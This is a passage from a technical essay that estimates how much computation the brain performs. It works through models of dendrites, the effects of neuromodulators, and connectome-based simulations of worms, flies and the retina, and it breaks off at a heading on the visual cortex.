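The multiplication treats every neuron as a large cortical pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have too few inputs to need a seven-layer network. Counting only the 16 billion cortical neurons gives a total of 1.6e20.

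Many of the FLOPs per cell are also avoidable. The simulated cell has 1,278 input channels and each later layer has 128, so the first layer holds at least 62% of the weights. Each input channel carries no spike in the great majority of milliseconds, so a program that works only when a spike arrives could skip nearly all of that layer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also describe their network's size as an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network that does as well.

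In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had used a different method to reach almost the same total, 1.075e21 FLOP/s. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network and dendritic spikes to max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest of several neighbouring signals. A granule cell's filter covered three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps, and a Purkinje cell's covered about 10 by 1,000 by 5. He called the total a lower bound because it left out learning, gene regulation and protein signalling, among other things. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

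Dettmers attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, where his figures give 100 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 synapses each, or 1e13 synapses. If granule cells fire three times per second, his estimate of total computation is equivalent to about 36 million FLOPs per synaptic event there. He assumed much higher rates, saying that most neurons take in input and fire 50 to 1,000 times per second. He acknowledged that simpler methods reproduce the activity of real neurons with much less computation, but chose convolution because a network built from it can learn. His estimate is therefore the computation needed for one way of modeling the cell.

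The two totals of 1e21 do not support each other, because Dettmers's comes almost entirely from the cerebellum, while the other is based on a cortical cell unlike most neurons in the cerebellum.

### The same cell with five thousand parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for smaller fits. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. Their ELM neuron is a small model that carries information forward in time, while the convolutional network has to look back over a window of past input at every step. Each millisecond it

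- adds up the weighted inputs to each branch, letting earlier inputs fade over about 5 milliseconds
- passes the branch totals, along with the cell's current memory, through a small network with one hidden layer
- uses the result to update 10 to 20 memory units, which fade at different speeds
- reads the spike probability and the voltage from the memory units.

| Model fitted to the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC |
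|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Smallest good ELM fit | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| ELM with branches | 8,104 | about 0.992 |
| ELM without branches | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| LSTM (a standard network with memory) | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The smallest good fit has nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network. It still has to be nonlinear, since removing the hidden layer reduced accuracy considerably. Scrambling which synapses belonged to which branch also made the fit worse, as it should if clustered inputs have a special effect. But a plain sum within each branch was enough, and adding a fixed nonlinearity to every branch made the fit slightly worse. The formula of Poirazi and colleagues therefore simplifies this cell, in which the nonlinear steps seem to involve several branches and the recent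 past.

The size of this fit gives a new estimate of the computation needed. Of its 5,329 parameters, 2,925 are synaptic weights (45 branches with 65 synapses each), which a program needs only when a spike arrives. The small network has 60 inputs (the 45 branch totals and 15 memory units), 30 hidden units and 15 outputs, and so 2,250 weights. One multiplication and one addition per weight comes to 4,500 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 5,000 with the remaining operations. For 16 billion cortical neurons, the total is 8e16 FLOP/s, below Carlsmith's upper figure of 1e17. Purkinje cells are more elaborate, but there are at most about 30 million of them. Even if each needed 100 times as much computation as a cortical cell, they would add only 1.5e16 FLOP/s.

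The extra memory is small. If every cortical neuron had its own copy of the roughly 2,400 parameters that aren't synaptic weights, the total would be about 4e13, compared with the 1.5e14 to 3.3e14 synapses in the cortex. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning changes only the input weights, in which case cells of the same type could share the other parameters.

### What the fits leave out

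Both networks imitate a simulation, so they reproduce any mistakes in it. The simulated cell also received random input, whereas inputs in a living brain arrive in patterns. These patterns might use fewer of the cell's abilities or depend on ones that random input rarely triggers. The cell had 1,278 input channels, while Lennie puts the average human cortical neuron at 17,500 synapses. Extra synapses on existing branches would add only synaptic events, but extra branches would make the small network larger.

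The fitted models also don't learn as the cell would. Some experiments suggest that experience changes how strongly a branch responds. If it does, simulated cells can't share the parameters that set this response, and the program has to update them. Spieler and colleagues caution that their training method isn't biologically plausible and that their model doesn't explain how a neuron works.

The necessary size also depends on how close the fit must be. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, fitted larger and larger ELM neurons to the same cell. The avoidable error in predicting its voltage fell steadily as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. The AUC of 0.991 that defines a good fit is just the score the convolutional network achieved, and nobody has shown that a circuit would work worse with a looser fit.

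### Human cells compared with rat cells

Human neurons may need larger models than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks trained to imitate a human and a rat cell from cortical layers 2 and 3. With 128 units per layer, the networks predicted the human cell's spikes less accurately than the rat cell's at every network depth. The review attributes this difference to human neurons' larger, more complex dendrites and to their NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

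*Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. In the CA3 region of the hippocampus, the figures are 12.5 for humans and 7.5 for rats. Length varies a lot between cortical cells, with a standard deviation of 5.5 millimetres in humans.

*Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports many narrow points along human dendrites and proposes that they create small compartments where strong local responses can start. *Of mice and men* finds in computer reconstructions that human cells in layers 2 and 3 form more complex networks than mouse cells, although they are packed less densely, and attributes the greater complexity to the shape of their dendrites. The synapse count already includes that kind of complexity,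 because it lies in the connections. The unusually low density of ion channels in human neurons might make their dendrites less excitable than their size suggests.

If the network for a human cell needed twice as many branches, memory units and hidden units as the smallest one that fits a rat cell well, it would take 18,000 FLOPs per millisecond, four times as many as the rat network. The cortex would then take 2.9e17 FLOP/s. The doubling is a guess based on dendrite length, since the human comparison doesn't show how small a network can be and still fit well.

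### Whether brains use these abilities

Experiments on living animals show that dendritic spikes affect what neurons and animals do. In 2013, Smith and colleagues recorded directly from dendrites in the visual cortex of mice. Images triggered local dendritic spikes, and blocking a cell's NMDA receptors made it less selective for the tilt of a pattern. In 2016, Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report faint touches to a whisker. Calcium signals in the upper dendrites of some layer 5 cells tracked whether a mouse noticed the touch, and altering those dendrites' activity changed the faintest touch the mouse could detect.

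Neither result requires several dozen independent branches. In 2019, Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort imaged layer 5 cells in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that calcium signals mostly spread through all the upper dendrites at once and were closely coupled to activity in the cell body. Such a cell behaves more like two or three units than fifty, although calcium imaging can miss small events in single branches.

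Inputs with similar preferences don't always cluster. Jia and colleagues (2010) found that neighbouring inputs to cells in the mouse visual cortex often preferred different orientations. In ferrets, Wilson and colleagues (2016) found clusters of inputs with similar preferences, and cells with more clustering were more selective.

Adding dendrites to artificial networks can show whether dendrites would be useful. In 2025, Chavlis and Poirazi built image classifiers whose units had dendrites that each sampled only part of the image. With far fewer trainable weights, these networks matched or outperformed ordinary ones and were less prone to memorising their training data. The benefit came from restricted, structured connections, which require less computation.

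Dendrites might also help a network to learn. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) describes a model in which each neuron received sensory input and feedback from higher areas in separate compartments. This let different layers coordinate their weight changes, and the network learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network. Any computation that dendrites do for learning belongs in the allowance for learning.

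Spieler, Martius and Levina asked how complex units should be in a network with a fixed number of parameters, using networks of ELM neurons that predicted the next character of Wikipedia text. Networks with very simple units or very few units did badly. The best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, or 1,024 neurons with 25 each when the number of parameters was four times as large. They found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead. In this kind of network, more complex units can partly make up for having fewer of them. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network and finds that the best wiring for sensory input also depends on how complex the units are.

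A complex neuron doesn't necessarily outperform a perceptron, which is a single threshold unit, on a simple task. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell, with all its nonlinear dendritic channels, to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. It did about as well as a perceptron. However, they used the perceptron learning rule, which may not have made use of the dendrites.

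### How large the multiplier should be

The table gives the FLOP/s needed to update the cortex's 16 billion neurons every millisecond. The two-layer row assumes 50 branches per cell and 10 FLOPs per branch.

| Model of each cortical neuron | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 8e13 to 2e14 |
| Two layers | About 500 | 8e15 |
| Smallest good ELM fit (rat) | About 5,000 | 8e16 |
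| ELM with everything doubled (guess for a human cell) | About 18,000 | 2.9e17 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 1e7 | 1.6e20 |

The two-layer model would raise Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s about ninefold, and the ELM fits would raise it about 80- to 300-fold. The ELM figures apply if a model has to predict each cell's spikes to the millisecond. If the cortex relies mostly on firing rates, as London and colleagues concluded, that precision is unnecessary. The two-layer formula predicts rates, and updating it every 10 milliseconds would add 8e14 FLOP/s, which would less than double the total.

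A multiplier of about 10 for dendrites is the best supported, because NMDA receptors make neurons in the visual cortex of living mice more selective, and a two-layer model captures the main effect of NMDA spikes. A multiplier of 100 or more would require evidence that circuits depend on millisecond detail within single cells. The factor of a million that raises the estimate from 1e15 to 1e21 comes from the size of one fitted network, and a model with 1/2,000 as many parameters has since matched that network.

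## How neuromodulators change what circuits compute and learn

Neuromodulators can change how a neuron responds to the same input, so even a perfect model of its dendrites would sometimes be wrong. They include dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and a large family of short protein chains called neuropeptides. The standard estimate can reasonably leave them out if they adjust a few settings that many neurons share, but not if they carry separate signals to billions of places at once.

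### Slow chemicals that reach many cells

At an ordinary synapse, the transmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres, opens channels directly and stops acting within milliseconds. Neuromodulators can travel much further. *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state* describes how cells release them from a separate kind of vesicle, either beside a synapse or into the fluid between cells, where they last longer and spread. Carlsmith cites evidence that neuropeptides persist for minutes and reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so diffusing 100 micrometres takes about 25 million times as long as crossing the 20-nanometre gap.

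Their receptors are slow too. Most activate a protein inside the cell, starting a chain of reactions that can alter ion channels, transmitter release or plasticity. These effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Cells also rarely release neuropeptides. In one part of the pituitary gland, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle.

### One set of weights, two tasks

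A simple formula covers the effect on a neuron's response:

output = f(g × (w·x) + b)

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and f turns the total into an output. The modulator sets the gain g, which scales the neuron's response to its inputs, and the offset b, which makes the neuron more or less excitable regardless of the input.

Suppose a neuron receives a light signal and a sound signal, each with a weight of 1, and fires when the total reaches 1.

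| Chemical state | g | b | Light only | Sound only | Both | What the neuron detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 1, fires | 1, fires | 2, fires | Either signal |
| Lower gain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, silent | 0.5, silent | 1, fires | Both together |
| Lower excitability | 1 | −1 | 0, silent | 0, silent | 1, fires | Both together |

The weights are the same in every row. In a neuron this simple, g and b only move the threshold, since the neuron fires when w·x reaches (1 − b)/g. A program could therefore store the threshold as one number, change it when the chemical state changes, and do no extra work at each step.

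With several neurons, a modulator can also control which information gets through. Suppose one neuron responds to light, another responds to sound, and a third fires when their outputs add up to at least 0.5. If the modulator sets the first two gains to 1 and 0.2, the third neuron responds to light but not to sound. With gains of 0.2 and 1, it responds to sound but not to light. Storing two settings for each of 1e11 neurons takes 2e11 numbers per chemical state, while storing a separate set of weights for each task would take up to 1e15 numbers per task.

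Changing the gain has more complicated effects in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back to one another. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes work in which changing the gain in a trained network altered how it switched between two interpretations of the same input. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) models a network in which the context changes both the neurons' excitability and the strength of individual synapses. Each synapse's scaling factor depends on how sensitive its sending and receiving neurons are to that context. A program can handle this with a second running sum for each neuron, which takes 3 FLOPs per synaptic event instead of 1. With 30 such influences active at once, it would take 61 FLOPs per event, still below the 100 in Carlsmith's high estimate.

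### The crab's stomach

The best-studied example of modulation in a real circuit is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces a slow rhythm for chewing (the gastric mill rhythm) and a faster one for pumping and filtering the chewed food (the pyloric rhythm). *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that both circuits work much as they do in the animal after researchers remove the stomach's nervous system and keep it in salt solution.

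In the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in turn. The pacemaker neurons fire a burst that inhibits the other two groups. When the burst ends, those groups rebound one after the other, and then the pacemaker neurons fire again. In lobsters, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

*Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), a review by Eve Marder, concludes that the wiring diagram provides only "a minimal structure" and that the chemical environment determines which circuit is actually at work. More than 30 substances act on the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. *Dopamine*, a review of dopamine's role in movement, describes how modulators draw individual neurons into one rhythm or the other. Dopamine alone changes several kinds of ion channel in the pyloric neurons, the strength of their synapses, and the site on the axon where spikes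 start. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs* (2015), Hamood, Haddad and colleagues cut off the ganglion's supply of modulators in crabs. Within 30 minutes the pyloric rhythm had slowed and the relative timing of its neurons had shifted, and neither recovered.

A circuit this sensitive to chemistry can still work without exact parameters. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study in which Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron pyloric circuit, combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each of seven synapses. About 20% of the networks fired in the right order, and 2.2% also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements of the rhythm. Nearly every synapse could have any of the tested strengths, from zero to very strong, in some working network.

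Specifying one of the 20 million networks takes about 24 bits, but narrowing the choice to the 2.2% that work takes only 5.5. A model of this circuit can therefore store its parameters at low precision and doesn't have to match any particular animal. But the parameters have to be chosen together, because 98% of the combinations fail.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder simplified the circuit by merging neurons and leaving out two types. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary as much as Prinz and colleagues concluded. A real circuit also has to work in many chemical states, which could narrow the range of parameters that work. In follow-up simulations that added dopamine, the networks that still behaved correctly differed widely in some parameters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than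 intrinsic conductances* added a modulatory current to the same model and tested 100 parameter sets with similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels, which are a common target of modulators.

Carlsmith suggests that a program could reproduce the rhythms without modelling neurons. Marder told him that some of the circuit's biophysical machinery serves to move it smoothly from one mode to another, which most models can't do. She gave the example of walking slowly or quickly. A program that stored one pattern per mode would jump between patterns, and two parameter sets that behave the same in one mode may behave differently during the transition to the next.

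Simulating smooth transitions probably doesn't require much arithmetic. Simulating 30 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes about 3.6e7 FLOP/s. If each neuron has eight types of channel and 30 substances can act on every type, there are 7,200 possible effects, and updating them all ten times a second at 2 FLOPs each adds 0.4%. Measuring the effects is harder. If every pair of substances combined in its own way, there would be more than 100,000 further effects to measure.

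### A chemical map of the worm

*C. elegans* was the first animal to have its complete wiring diagram mapped, and researchers now have a draft map of its peptide signals too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) counts two neurons as linked if one makes a peptide and the other makes a receptor that responds to it at low concentrations in laboratory tests. The neurons must also be close enough for the peptide to pass between them, which the paper defines as having fibres in the same nerve bundle (short range) or the same part of the body (mid range).

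| Type of link | Share of possible connections | Approximate number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Monoamines (dopamine, serotonin and similar) | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| Peptides, short range | 34% | 31,000 |
| Peptides, mid range | 44% | 40,000 |

Only about 5% of the neuron pairs with a short-range peptide link also share a synapse. One pair has at least 18 different peptide-receptor combinations between them. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so a model of the worm based only on its synapses would leave them unconnected, but they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system.

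The map shows possible signals. The number of links in use at any moment could be far smaller, because a neuron may make a peptide but rarely release it. The map may also miss some links, because the researchers set a strict threshold for whether a neuron makes a peptide or receptor. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* found that related worms have the same types of neuron but differ significantly in which of them make which peptides and receptors, so a species' chemical map can't be inferred from its wiring or from the map of a close relative.

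How signals spread matters more for computation than the number of links. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that a few hubs broadcast the worm's monoamine signals to many neurons. If all the neurons in a bundle meet the same concentration, a program needs only one number per chemical per bundle, however many cells respond. Most of the individual peptide networks are harder to simplify this way because they connect restricted sets of neurons. Peptides are probably just as widespread in mammals, since Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and several peptide receptors.

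### Learning with a third factor

Neuromodulators also influence which changes a synapse keeps. A three-factor rule makes Hebbian learning depend on a modulator as well as on the sending and receiving neurons. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, write one version as

new trace = (1 − η) × old trace + η × sender's activity × receiver's activity

change in weight = M × trace

The trace is a temporary record at each synapse that its two neurons were recently active together, and η sets how fast the trace fades. M is the modulator's signal. In the cited experiments, dopamine could act on activity from up to about a second earlier.

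Suppose a synapse's trace halves every 0.2 seconds and a reward releases dopamine. A synapse that was active 0.2 seconds earlier still has half its trace, and one that was active a second earlier has 1/32, so the first changes 16 times as much. If the reward is worse than expected, the dopamine signal M is negative and both synapses weaken. Every synapse receives the same signal, so the differences in how much they change come from their own recent activity.

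Carlsmith allows 3 to 5 FLOPs for each update under a rule of this kind, which comes to between 5e14 and 8e14 FLOP/s at Lennie's firing rate and 1e15 synapses. A shared modulator signal also means that the program only has to update a synapse when a spike arrives. All the traces fade in the same way between spikes, so the program can keep one running total of the modulator's effect for a whole region and apply it to each synapse at its next spike. If every synapse had its own modulator signal, the program would need 1e15 running totals.

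However, a single reward signal trains a large network slowly, because it also strengthens synapses that were active by coincidence, and these errors cancel out only over many repetitions. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that people need less data than they would if they learned only from rewarded random changes. The brain probably combines three-factor rules with more specific feedback.

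### Modulators as settings

In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators control the settings of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses rewards to learn which actions to take.

| Modulator | Setting in Doya's proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Error in the predicted reward | A reward of 1 when the animal expected 0.4 gives a signal of +0.6 |
| Serotonin | How much distant rewards count | A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value at a setting of 0.9 and 90% at 0.99 |
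| Noradrenaline | How consistently the animal picks the better option | With options worth 1 and 0.5, it picks the better one 62% of the time at a setting of 1 and 99% at 10 |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | An error of 1 moves the estimate by 0.1 or by 0.5 |

The proposal is probably too simple, since each of these chemicals has several receptors and different effects in different brain regions. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that acetylcholine and noradrenaline instead signal expected and unexpected uncertainty, respectively. If either account is roughly right, these signals are a few numbers that need almost no computation but determine how well the whole system learns.

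Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed a different role for dopamine. They trained a recurrent network on many related tasks, using a reward-prediction signal like dopamine's to change its weights, and then froze the weights. The network still learned new tasks. Given two unfamiliar slot machines, it tried both and settled on the one that paid more. Its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed, so its ongoing activity could keep track of the results. In this account, dopamine slowly trains a network that can then learn quickly without weight changes, and this fast learning needs no operations beyond those for running the network.

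Miconi and colleagues' experiments suggest a limit to learning from activity alone. In each episode, a network of 200 neurons had about 15 trials to work out which of four random 20-bit patterns was the target, using only the rewards for its answers. Networks with fixed weights failed, as did networks whose weights changed by a Hebbian rule with a constant rate. Networks that produced their own modulator signal, and so controlled when their weights changed, learned the task. Modulated networks also collected more reward than unmodulated ones in a maze with a hidden goal.

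The simplest modulated version replaces the constant learning rate with M, which the network computes as one extra output. Each connection takes exactly as many operations as before, and the network succeeds on this task only with modulation.

The gains on other problems are smaller. Miconi and colleagues also added modulated plasticity to language models with 4.8 million and 24.2 million parameters, very small by current standards, and reported better predictions than standard networks with the same number of parameters. In 2024, Costacurta and colleagues let a small subnetwork scale the connections of a larger one from moment to moment. The combined network learned a set of standard tasks more accurately than similar networks without modulation and generalised better. The researchers also showed mathematically that this scaling can act like the gates that engineers build into artificial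 memory networks, so networks with these gates may already have some of the benefits of modulation. *Walking the Weight Manifold* (2025) extends the idea by letting context move a network through a continuous range of weights.

### Few operations, many unknowns

For an engineer, the hard part is mostly finding the design. Miconi and colleagues let training discover when to release the modulator. In animals, evolution discovered this, and the 1e24 FLOP that Forethought estimates for human lifetime learning doesn't include evolution's search. Trying every combination of ten values for each of Doya's four settings would take 10,000 runs, or 1e28 FLOP if each run trained a brain-sized system from scratch. Engineers would use smaller systems and more efficient searches, but the search could still take far more computation than the modulators themselves.

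The design of peptide signaling might take little space to write down. The worm has about 160 genes for peptides and 150 for their receptors, and humans have similar numbers. If the human brain had 3,000 types of neuron, a list of which of these genes each type uses would fit in about 120 kilobytes, though it would leave out what the peptides do.

The argument that modulators need few operations depends on how many places receive a separate signal. The table assumes 30 substances at each place, 10 updates per second, and 5 FLOPs per update.

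| Smallest unit with its own chemical signal | Number of units | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of brain tissue 0.05 millimetres wide | 1e10 | 1.5e13 |
| Neuron | 1e11 | 1.5e14 |
| Dendritic branch in the cortex (50 per cell) | 8e11 | 1.2e15 |
| Synapse | 1e15 | 1.5e18 |

Signals to groups of cells or to single neurons would add little to a total of 1e15 FLOP/s. Signals to separate branches would roughly double it, and signals to separate synapses would exceed the top of Carlsmith's range. Peptides travel long distances in the worm, which is evidence against such fine targeting, at least for those peptides. Carlsmith cites a description of peptides as messages from one population of neurons to another, but he cautions that some chemical signals may be faster or more precise.

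Adam Marblestone, another expert Carlsmith consulted, thought it hard to rule out that slow chemical processes are numerous enough to matter in total. Carlsmith also cites an estimate by Upinder Bhalla (2014) that chemistry performs about a million "computations per second" in each neuron. Over 1e11 neurons, that would be 1e17 per second, as much as Carlsmith's high estimate for all the synapses. Bhalla's estimate covers far more chemistry than neuromodulation, and much of that chemistry may be cell maintenance.

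## Simple models that reproduce what circuits do

Dendrites and neuromodulators add to the computation needed to do a circuit's job only if a model without them does that job worse. Researchers can test this by building the simpler model and comparing it with the animal. Three simulated neurons can produce the crab's stomach rhythm, and a network with a few thousand parameters can imitate a cortical cell. Larger cases range from the 302 neurons of a worm to parts of the visual cortex. If a model reproduces something a circuit does, the model's FLOP/s are enough for that function.

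### A worm and a fly

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case, since biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but Larson's judgement that no model captures even half of the behaviour of its nervous system is only slightly out of date. A newer model joins the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a copy of the whole nervous system. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, other groups use the anatomy to constrain a model and then fit it to recordings from the worm's neurons. Treating the wiring as a simple linear system has picked out several circuits that biologists already knew.

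The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons, but simple models of it have done much better. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the visual system that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and its 1.5 million connections follow a connectome, a wiring map made from electron microscope images. Each neuron is a leaky compartment with one voltage, except that the largest type has one compartment for each patch of the visual field. The model leaves out electrical synapses, neuromodulators and most of the nonlinear behaviour of chemical synapses.

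Neurons of the same type share their settings, so the model has only 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type, and a strength for each kind of connection. The researchers found these values by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Many neurons in this system respond either to brightening or to dimming, and experiments had established which for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten versions was correct for all 32. The network also reproduced the responses of T4 and T5 cells, which respond to bright and dark edges, respectively, moving in a particular direction. It incorrectly predicted how one cell type that feeds T5 cells responds to brief flashes.

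These results needed both the wiring and the training. A network with the correct wiring and random settings still predicted which cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, but it predicted direction poorly. A network built with only the connections between cell types, not individual cells, also did badly after training.

Performing the task well was only weak evidence that a version worked like the fly. For one type of T4 cell, the 50 versions fell into three groups: the cell preferred upward motion in one, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors differed by only about 1%. A replacement for this circuit could probably work in any of these ways, as long as the circuits that receive its output had learned along with it.

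Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fly's whole central brain with 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. One neuron's effect on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them. The only adjustable number is how strongly one synapse acts on the receiving cell. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the researchers set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

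They then activated neurons in the model and used light to activate the same neurons in live flies. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Ten of those did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no extension for every type would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types caused it. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they tested were correct, or 84% excluding these 106.

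Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons that respond to low salt attracts the fly. The model instead predicted that they would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and the flies behaved that way. In a circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses on the same cell. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly, and recordings matched this prediction. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, the sugar signal reached the motor neuron in 1 of 100 runs instead of all of them.

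The errors came mostly where the model leaves something out. Its neurons are silent unless something drives them, so inhibiting an inhibitory cell that is already silent has no effect. This may explain why the model was wrong about two inhibitory cell types. It also missed the importance of the Usnea cell type. When the researchers disabled a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, the effect was the same as silencing those cells. This suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

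This model has no body, so it predicts the firing of motor neurons but not movement. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) later used the fly's wiring to move a complete simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) gets behaviour from a simulated brain and nerve cord without any training. If other groups can repeat this, it will be stronger evidence than a trained model provides, because training can adjust a model's settings to make up for missing biology.

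Models like these need little computation. Updating 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons every millisecond takes about 6e8 to 1.7e9 FLOP/s, and if each neuron fired once per second, the synapses would add only about 5e7 FLOP/s. A laptop can do this. The models also run on specialised hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) ran the fly's connectome on 12 Intel chips designed for spiking networks, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a version with 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip.

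Peptides probably help explain why the fly has been easier to model than the worm. Shiu and colleagues cite studies in which the worm's wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spreads between its neurons, and the worm has over ten times as many possible short-range peptide links as synaptic ones. But researchers have also attempted less with the fly. Shiu and colleagues tested short pathways from taste or touch to a few output neurons, while the worm's modellers want to explain the activity and behaviour of the whole animal. A model of all the fly's behaviour might fail just as badly.

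### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the computation it performs from his experience with robot vision. Each ganglion cell reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and a robot's program needed about 100 instructions to detect one of these. At ten images per second, the calculation is

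1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13.

Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, suppresses vision while the eyes jump, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Moravec's estimate of 1e9 may therefore be too low, although none of these functions obviously takes much arithmetic. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that a simplified model can capture the chemistry of light adaptation, and Carlsmith's notes mention one with three variables.

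Later models try to predict the ganglion cells' spikes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions for natural scenes had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, while the retina's own reliability was 0.8. A two-layer recurrent network from Batty and colleagues (2017) explained about 80% of the variance in primate cells' responses, excluding random variation between repeats.

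Carlsmith estimates that the salamander network takes about 1e7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate network about 1e8, far more than the 1,000 Moravec allowed. For a million ganglion cells, that comes to 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s. The models still do less than the retina, since they take small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changing light.

The figures per cell are also partly arbitrary, because most of the salamander network's computation is in its first layer, which all the cells share. Predicting one cell takes 2e10 FLOP/s, and predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24e10. Carlsmith divided the second figure by 2,500. If he had used the figure for one cell alone, his estimate for the retina would have been 2e16 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times higher.

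These networks are probably much larger than the job requires. Their designers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to keep them small. An image classifier from the same period used about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images per second, each with 20 times as many pixels as the salamander network's input. It presumably had to detect edges, as the retina does, and also name the object. The networks' excess size therefore probably explains most of the 10,000-fold gap between Moravec's estimate and the salamander network, though some of the gap may come from retinal functions that he left out.

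### Visual cortex

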